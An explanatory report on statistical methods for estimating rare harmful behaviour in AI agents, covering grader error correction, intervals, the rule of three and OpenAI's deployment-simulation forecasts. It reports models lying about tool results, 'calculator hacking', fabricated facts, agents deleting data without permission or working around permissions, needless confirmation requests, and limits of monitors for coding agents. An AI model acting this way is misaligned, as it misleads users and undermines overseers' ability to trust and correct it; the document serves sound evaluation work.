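If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the true harm rate is 0.1%, then 100,000 episodes contain 100 harms. The grader flags 90 of them, along with about 100 of the 99,900 harmless episodes. Slightly more than half of its 190 flags are therefore false, and the raw rate of 0.19% is nearly twice the true one. The correction gives (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, which is about 0.001, the true rate.

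*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected score is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. For the grader in this example, the threshold is about 1%, above which missed harms outnumber false flags.

The correction needs accurate values for sensitivity and specificity, which the developer has to estimate from runs that people have also labelled. If the specificity were really 99.8%, the same 190 flags would give a harm rate below zero. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their interval. For *n* graded episodes, *m*₁ labelled harmful runs and *m*₀ labelled harmless runs, with *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

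[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

If people have labelled 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless runs, the standard error is about 0.11 percentage points, which is larger than the harm rate. Almost all of it comes from the specificity term. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take about 80,000 labelled harmless runs, so people might as well grade the whole test.

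Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected model grader gives a more precise estimate than human labels on the same number of test runs. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the harm is rare, their condition is roughly that the grader's error rate must be below the harm rate. None of the seven models they examined met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, where the two outcomes are far more balanced than harm and no harm usually are.

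A weak grader makes the correction less reliable, because the denominator approaches zero as the grader's verdicts approach guesswork. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that small errors in the measured sensitivity or specificity can then severely bias the corrected rate. Using the same sensitivity and specificity measurements for several models can also bias the comparison between them.

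### Can one validation serve several agents?

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if harm is much more common in the labelled runs than in the test, so a developer can fill the labelled set with harmful runs to measure sensitivity. But they assume that the grader's error rates on harmful runs and on harmless runs are the same in both sets. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this assumption can fail because a grader's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a developer can't in general carry them over from one agent to another.

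An audit in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) supports the warning. It covers 855 pairs of responses from agents with and without access to memories of earlier work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 graded both responses in each pair, and a person checked the labels.

| Responses | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
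| Without memory | 79 | 4 | 35 | 737 | 95% | 95% |
| With memory | 175 | 2 | 112 | 566 | 99% | 83% |

The grader flagged 33.6% of the responses with memory, whereas the person judged 20.7% unsafe. Correcting the 33.6% with the error rates from the responses without memory only lowers it to 32%. An evaluator who had carefully validated the grader on the agent without memory would therefore still have overstated the harm rate of the agent with memory by about half. When the study tried to isolate the violations caused by memory, 80 of the grader's 161 flags were false.

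For rare harms, it is usually better to have people read every flagged run and to check separately for misses. Suppose the grader flagged 25 of the coding agent's 10,000 runs, and engineers who read them confirmed the 12 deletions. The engineers then read 500 of the other 9,975 runs at random and found no deletions. Up to 0.6% of the unflagged runs could still contain deletions, which would be about 60 runs.

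The engineers can do better by reading the transcripts where a miss is most likely. If the command log has a deletion command in 700 of the unflagged episodes, they can read all 700. If that is too many, they can read a random half and count each harm they find as two. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends this kind of audit, in which each run has a known probability of selection. Picking whichever transcripts look interesting can uncover harms, but gives no basis for estimating the total number.

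Measuring how often graders miss harms is worth the effort. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies graders of live agents that handle transactions, and distinguishes defects visible within one turn from those visible only by following the agent's state across several turns. It argues that a measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported figure, as well as being reported beside it. At the detection rate in the title, 12 flagged harms would imply 60 actual harms.

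### The interval around a count

Even with a perfect grader, 12 deletions in 10,000 episodes could come from a range of true rates. Another 10,000 episodes might have produced 8 or 17. If the episodes are independent and have the same chance of harm, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 6 to 21 per 10,000. Over the company's 200,000 tasks next month, that would mean an estimated 240 deletions, with a range of about 120 to 420.

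The width of the error range depends mostly on the number of harm events. To know a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, a developer needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At a rate of 12 events per 10,000 episodes, that takes about 80,000 episodes.

The interval changes when the company weights the three groups of tasks by their share of real use. The weighted estimate was 5 deletions per 10,000, with a range of about 2 to 12 from a method designed for weighted sums of small counts. Because code editing makes up 80% of the work, the one deletion in 5,000 code-editing episodes accounts for two-thirds of the variance. If the company can run more episodes, most of them should be code editing, even though the agent is most dangerous when freeing disk space.

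### When no run contains a harm

The true rate can be above zero even when every run is clean. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is almost exactly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

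If a grader that catches every harm finds none in 10,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a month of 200,000 tasks would produce about 60 harms. If the grader catches only 90% of harms, the upper bound rises to 3.3 in 10,000, and if it catches only 20%, the bound rises to 15 in 10,000.

By the same calculation, testing quickly becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a death, *n* miles without a death support the claim with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That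 would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost reached the smaller distance in real traffic. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes alone. But serious and fatal crashes together are common enough to count, and Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than it expects of human drivers. An AI developer can similarly count milder versions of a catastrophic harm, but then has to argue that the rates of the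 milder and catastrophic harms rise and fall together. Sandbox runs cost less than driving, but showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100 million episodes would still take about 300 million episodes without it. Some methods need far fewer samples but rely on further assumptions.

The rule of three gives an upper bound, and treating it as the estimate causes problems later. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that bounds chosen for caution can have the opposite effect in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose the company looks for 20 kinds of harm in 10,000 runs and finds none. Adding the bounds gives 60 in 10,000. But no run contained a harm of any kind, so the bound for all 20 together is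 still 3 in 10,000. Comparisons can also mislead, because a model with 1,000 clean runs has a bound ten times as high as one with 10,000, even if the two behave identically.

For calculations that need a single number, Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces *K* events in *N* runs with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). Zero in 10,000 becomes 0.5 in 10,000. An older convention, Laplace smoothing, gives 1 in 10,000, so the choice of formula alone doubles the estimate. Winkler and colleagues prefer to use what is already known about the case rather than a standard formula. For the coding agent, its predecessor's deletion rate would be the obvious starting point, if the two agents are similar enough.

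A search for unknown harms needs each kind of harm to appear more than once. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 responses from real use for new kinds of misbehaviour. For a kind that never appeared, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4 per 100,000. Their threshold was higher, at 2.9 per 100,000, because they required ten appearances before relying on the audit and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that the audit would find every kind that appeared at least ten times.

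### Repeated runs of one scenario

An agent can behave differently each time it runs the same scenario, because the model samples its output at random, tools sometimes fail, and services sometimes respond slowly or refuse requests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) shows that reporting a single run hides this variation. If an agent does harm in 10% of runs of a scenario, a single run has a 90% chance of looking safe.

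Repeating a scenario gives the developer a better estimate of the risk in that scenario, but little information about others. Suppose the agent does harm half the time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, for an overall rate of 1%. A developer who draws 100 scenarios at random has a 13% chance of drawing none of the dangerous ones. If that happens, running each of the 100 scenarios 50 times yields 5,000 clean runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06%, far below the true 1%.

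Statisticians describe the problem with the *intraclass correlation* *ρ*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios rather than between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if every scenario is equally risky, and 1 if each scenario always ends the same way. With *m* runs of each scenario and *N* runs in all, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is approximately

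*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 scenarios, 50 runs each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 runs are equivalent to 5,000 / 15.7, or about 318, independent runs. If no events occur, the upper bound on the rate is then about 0.9%. Repeating the same 100 scenarios more often barely helps, since even unlimited runs would be equivalent to only 333 independent ones. Spreading the 5,000 runs over 1,000 scenarios, five runs each, would make them equivalent to about 2,270 independent runs and lower the bound to 0.13%.

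The 0.3 is an assumption, and it can't be checked using runs without harm events, because results that are all zero have no variance from which to estimate a correlation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 39.4% across three agent tasks, which shows that such correlations can be large. But that figure describes task scores and differences between agent configurations, so it doesn't establish the value for harm events. A developer can try several values, or use one estimated from an earlier model that did do harm in the same scenarios. If some runs did produce harm, the developer can compute the interval by resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs. Variants that a language model generated from the same seed task count as one scenario in this calculation.

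The smaller bound, 0.06%, is correct if the company wants only the average rate over those 100 scenarios, because repeated runs that each start from a fresh environment are independent for that purpose. This can help when comparing two versions of an agent on a fixed test. It isn't a bound on the rate in next month's work, which will include other scenarios.

### Decisions made after seeing the results

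The interval assumes that the developer would have done the same analysis whatever the runs had shown. In practice, someone sees a harm event, notices that the tool had responded slowly, that the task was unrealistic, or that the data was only temporary, and excludes the run. Each exclusion may be defensible, but if nobody checks the clean runs for the same faults, the estimated rate falls for reasons unrelated to the agent.

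Repeating a test until it passes has a similar effect. With a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has no harmful ones 37% of the time. A team that adjusts the instructions after each failure, without lowering the harm rate, has a 75% chance of getting at least one clean batch in three attempts. If it reports only that batch, its bound of 0.3% looks like the result of a single test. The team should report every batch and say what changed between them. To check the results as they arrive and stop when it has seen enough, it needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the test stops. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends confidence sequences for monitoring.

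A dated plan written before the results are known makes later changes visible, though it can't prevent all of them. Williams and colleagues registered their tests for the GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance, then found an error after seeing the outcomes. Fixing it strengthened a competing method and raised one p-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if their method were no better) from 0.006 to 0.047. They published both figures and advised readers not to treat the corrected result as confirmatory.

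### What to report

A percentage alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. For the coding agent, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm events | 12 confirmed deletions from 25 flags |
| Exposure | 10,000 episodes, with the number in which the agent had access to data it could delete |
| Scenarios | 10,000 different tasks, one run each, with the number of templates behind them |
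| Exclusions | Crashed, timed-out and ungradable runs, by reason |
| Grader error | People read all flags and all 700 unflagged runs with a deletion command |
| Raw rate | 12 per 10,000, 95% interval 6 to 21 |
| Weighted rate | 5 per 10,000, 95% interval 2 to 12, with the shares used |
| Analysis | Date of the plan, and every later change |

The exposure entry matters most when the count is zero. If the agent got stuck at a login page in 4,000 of 10,000 clean runs, only 6,000 runs tested its behaviour, and the bound for an agent that gets past the login is 5 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. Readers who suspect a higher correlation or a less sensitive grader can recalculate the interval themselves if they have the counts, the number of templates and the exclusions.

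## Forecasting rates by replaying past conversations

A developer with an older model in use can skip much of the work of writing scenarios by replaying that model's past conversations. In this method, called deployment simulation, the unreleased model writes a new final response to each conversation, and the share of bad responses is the forecast of their rate in real use.

Three OpenAI researchers described a forerunner of the method in a December 2025 blog post. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether the rate of a misbehaviour was about to rise very significantly. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a much larger study that forecast the rates themselves and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

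### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards what followed.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in an environment as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
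4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, freezes a grader for each kind, and counts. The rate among the replayed responses is the forecast.
5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

Because the replayed conversations are a uniform sample, there is no need to estimate the shares *wₛ* separately. Real conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

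Using the same grader before and after the release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags 10 harmless responses in every 100,000, it will probably do so both times, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. A close match is therefore evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but it doesn't show that the grader flags the right responses.

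### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four "Thinking" models: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover deceptive conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background.

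The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecasts deserve the most weight. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation, and registered a revised set on 20 April. The study tests the revised set, which was made after the release but before the team first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The team describes the March set as made before the release, but it seems to have come a day after. The measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which puts the release on 5 March.

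The study compares the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate will be the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a fixed set of prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn the test scores into rates, the team used data from only three earlier models to fit a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate.

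### Did the rates go up or down?

The simulation and the difficult prompts both provide forecasts for 27 changes in rate, one for each of nine categories in each of three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16. Among the 13 changes where the real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7.

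The simulation alone was right on five of the 13 large changes. Three of those five concern extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe response to the difficult prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, and the team counted this as a miss. That seems reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't reveal a change. But it means half of the test's six misses come from one category that had become too easy. Without extremism, the simulation is right on 9 of 10 changes and the test on 7.

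The direction forecasts compare one simulated rate with another, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, but it would remain in a forecast of the rate itself.

### How close were the rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

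These figures are less impressive than they look, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones tend to stay rare. From the published GPT-5.4 rates we can calculate how well the assumption of no change would have done. Its correlation with the real rates is about 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation, and both have a median error of about 1.5. The simulation's value has to come from the categories that moved. It anticipated some of them very well and got others badly wrong, as this selection shows (per 100,000 responses):

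| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

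The worst miss was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain the difference, because in a sample of 200,000 responses the forecast corresponds to about three cases and the real rate to about 70.

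The registered tests score each forecast by how improbable it makes the real count. If the forecast rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* real responses are flagged, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. The team averaged the difference between two methods' scores over the categories. It then calculated how often a difference at least this favourable to the simulation would arise if each category were equally likely to favour either method.

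By this measure, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Common categories have the most influence on the average, and three of them largely decided the result. Lying about tools strongly favored the simulation, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking favored the assumption of no change. Excluding fabricated facts alone would have given the simulation the better average. The test is therefore only weak evidence that simulation is worse than assuming no change.

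The result also depended on a transcription error. The registered forecasts listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change seem less accurate than it was. Correcting the number raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but the team corrected this comparison after seeing the outcomes, so the result isn't confirmatory. The March forecasts, which lacked the later improvements, did not convincingly beat either assuming no change (*p* = 0.64) or using the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13).

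Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In those categories, the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of 11 cases and closer than the difficult prompts in 4 of 4. In the categories that changed less, it was closer in only 3 of 9 and 2 of 5 cases, respectively. Large changes matter most to a developer. But selecting categories this way guarantees that a forecast of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all 11, and nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

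### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because its environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations change between the old model and the new one. The team separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations. That gives three rates to compare:

- the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations;
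- the rate from GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations;
- GPT-5.4's rate in real use.

The first two rates come from the same environment, so any difference between them is due to the conversations. The second and third come from the same conversations, so any difference between them is due to the environment. If the three rates are 12, 10 and 20 per 100,000, the conversations make the forecast too high by a factor of 1.2 and the environment makes it too low by a factor of 2. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only about 1.7.

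For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the environment errors arose mainly because it generated the responses with different software from the live product's, a mismatch it has since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its software, but can't prevent changes in how users behave.

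The team published this split only for GPT-5.4, and an earlier miss suggests the opposite. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89. In the comparison for the next release, GPT-5.2's simulated rate is 100, presumably because the team was replaying GPT-5.2's own conversations. If so, the simulated environment was good enough, and a change in what people were asking for caused most of the miss.

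Conversations also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

A developer can do part of this check before a release by replaying its current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with the real rate. Suppose the coding company's current agent deleted data without permission in 8 of every 10,000 real tasks but in only 4 of every 10,000 replayed ones. If the new agent does so in 6 of every 10,000 replayed tasks, the company should expect more deletions than before, because the current agent's replayed rate was only 4. Comparing the 6 with the real rate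 of 8 would wrongly suggest an improvement.

The company could also scale the forecast up to 8 × 6/4 = 12 per 10,000 if it believes the replay misses the same share of deletions for both agents. This correction doesn't always help. For GPT-5.4, it would have raised the harassment forecast from 37 to about 54, closer to the real 63, but lowered the sexual content forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the real 110.

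OpenAI has since adopted the same check. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gives rates that differ from those in real use by a median factor of 1.2. The larger gaps are mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them.

### Finding faults that nobody was tracking

A fixed list of 20 categories can't reveal problems outside it, so the audit has to search the responses for faults that nobody has specified in advance. Williams and colleagues applied it retrospectively to a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before the release. They know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over the period. They acknowledge that one success with a fairly common fault is limited evidence.

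For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of fault would occur in real use at a rate above 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. This threshold follows from requiring ten appearances. A fault at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With up to ten new kinds, the chance that at least one appears fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. The audit found no new kind, as predicted.

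That threshold applies to the large post-release sample. With 200,000 replayed conversations, about as many as the team had from GPT-5.2, the same rule would give a threshold of 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 tracked categories, including extremism and self-harm, were rarer than that in GPT-5.4's real use. A replay of that size could easily miss a new fault as rare as these, and would almost certainly miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

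The calculation also assumes that the audit will detect every fault that appears 10 times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar test on a different system, the company's monitor for internal coding agents. OpenAI removed a known category from the monitor's instructions, then gave it examples of that category. The monitor grades severity from 0 to 4, and people mainly review grades 3 and 4. Of the examples that had originally received a 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3 again. A new fault might therefore be flagged but not reviewed by a person.

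### Replaying coding agents

A chat can be replayed from little more than the opening of the conversation. A coding agent's work is harder to replay because the agent may issue hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast.

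Williams and colleagues therefore used a tool simulator, as ToolEmu did, but gave it much more to work with. They replayed about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, now with GPT-5.5 as the agent. GPT-5.4 played the tools, with four aids:

- The original run. If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, it can get the same reply, including any temporary failure of a service.
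- A copy of the code as it was at the time. The simulator can execute commands on the copy if they need nothing from outside it.
- A searchable database of commands and replies from other runs, as examples of what real replies look like.
- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

To test realism, the team showed another instance of GPT-5.4 the real and the simulated continuation of the same run, in random order, and asked which was real. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

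A judge that can't tell two runs apart may still miss differences that affect the rate of harm. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so as judge it might miss flaws it had introduced as simulator. The team had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both roles. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of those in real use.

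The first of these aids, the original run, also helps least where the developer needs it most. It supplies the replies when the new agent does what the old one did, but if the agent does something new, such as trying to get around a permission, the simulator has to rely on the other aids or invent a reply. In the coding company's case, the simulator could accurately reproduce the deletion of a source file by deleting it from the copied code, but it would have to invent the result of deleting a customer database on another server.

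The replay of internal coding work predicted slightly more misaligned behaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, nearly all of it low severity. Some of the increase came from the agent treating existing work as its own, or making changes when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI reports that 0.01% of each model's responses reached severity 3 and none reached severity 4. It treats these results as evidence about internal use and warns that outside customers may use the agent differently.

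### Replays by outsiders

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when replaying recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were correct 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

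*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found forecast errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as in the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations sampled contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Overall, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Forecasts this accurate can separate a common fault from a very rare one, but can rarely show whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the last.

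Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, although some categories depend on it. A fabricated fact, for example, counts only if the reasoning shows that the model fabricated it knowingly. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. Errors increased most in forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where they roughly tripled.

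Companies can't share their users' chats with one another, but public conversations allow researchers to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll point out that ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or excessive compliance, may largely determine Petri's overall score too, so the correlation may not show that everyday chats reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. They also worry that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI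 model.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI used the replay again for the chat versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, except for a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health. It used a lenient threshold for significance (10%) and didn't correct for testing several categories, so either change could be due to chance.

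OpenAI never checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, because by July it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. In April, it forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for Sol and found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of that sixfold drop must therefore come from changes in the simulation, the graders or the conversations. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep its old graders working and run them on the new conversations, even after it builds better graders.

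### What the replay leaves out

In a replay, the new model writes a single response to a conversation in which the older model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tends to take conversations in a different direction, the sample won't include the situations that would result. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary. The forecast is also a rate per response. A hundred bad responses could come from a hundred users or from one very long conversation, so the rate can't be converted into a rate per conversation without knowing how the bad responses cluster.

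The study also leaves out much of ChatGPT's use. It covers only users who let OpenAI train on their data, and excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and everything that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People may well switch to a temporary chat before sharing a contract or a medical record, so the missing conversations could differ from the rest in the ways that matter for harm.

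The forecasts cover what the model writes before any filter acts on it. For that reason, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.4 card that it expected violations to be rarer in the product. The counts of deceptive behaviour also depend on how readable the model's reasoning is. If a later model reveals less in its reasoning, its measured rate of deception could fall even if it deceives just as often.

Past conversations can't show how people will use an ability that the older model lacked. All four models in the study belong to one family and served the same chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about larger jumps between models. If the coding company lets its new agent manage backups for the first time, its logs will contain no task in which an agent could have deleted a backup. The company would have to write those scenarios by hand and use a pilot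 to estimate their share of next month's work.

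## Estimating harms too rare to appear in the runs

A million sandbox runs have a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million episodes, yet a service handling 10 million episodes a day will produce that failure about once a day. Even if none of the million runs fails, the true failure rate could be up to about 3 per million at 95% confidence (the rule of three), or 30 failures a day for that service.

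Researchers have tried three ways to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in the runs. They extrapolate from the inputs that come closest to causing the failure, make it artificially common and then correct for the increase, or calculate its probability from the model's internal workings. All three methods use assumptions in place of the missing runs, and their forecasts can be badly wrong if real users' inputs come from a different distribution than the one the developer sampled.

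### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test of five small models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get round their training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

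The *elicitation probability* of an input is the probability that it draws a given behaviour from the model when a tester samples the output repeatedly. It separates an input that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the worst case among many more inputs than they test:

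1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share *S* of test inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
4. Among *n* inputs, the highest score should be near the level that a share of 1/*n* reaches. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives *ψ*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting back gives *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

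The slope *a* is negative because fewer inputs reach the higher scores. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

The line means that −log *p*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p*(*n*) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Another fall of a third takes it to 2.67, so the worst of 10,000 inputs should have a probability of about 0.2%. A further fall of a third takes it to 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 inputs should have a probability of about 1.7% and would produce the harm about once in 60 attempts.

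Harm can be likely across a deployment even when the worst input is very unlikely to elicit it. If 100,000 inputs each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harm is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of input *i*. They estimate it by simulation, drawing probabilities for ordinary inputs from the measured values and for extreme inputs from the fitted line.

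The main tests concern instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. In other tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give it a job and a personality) and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

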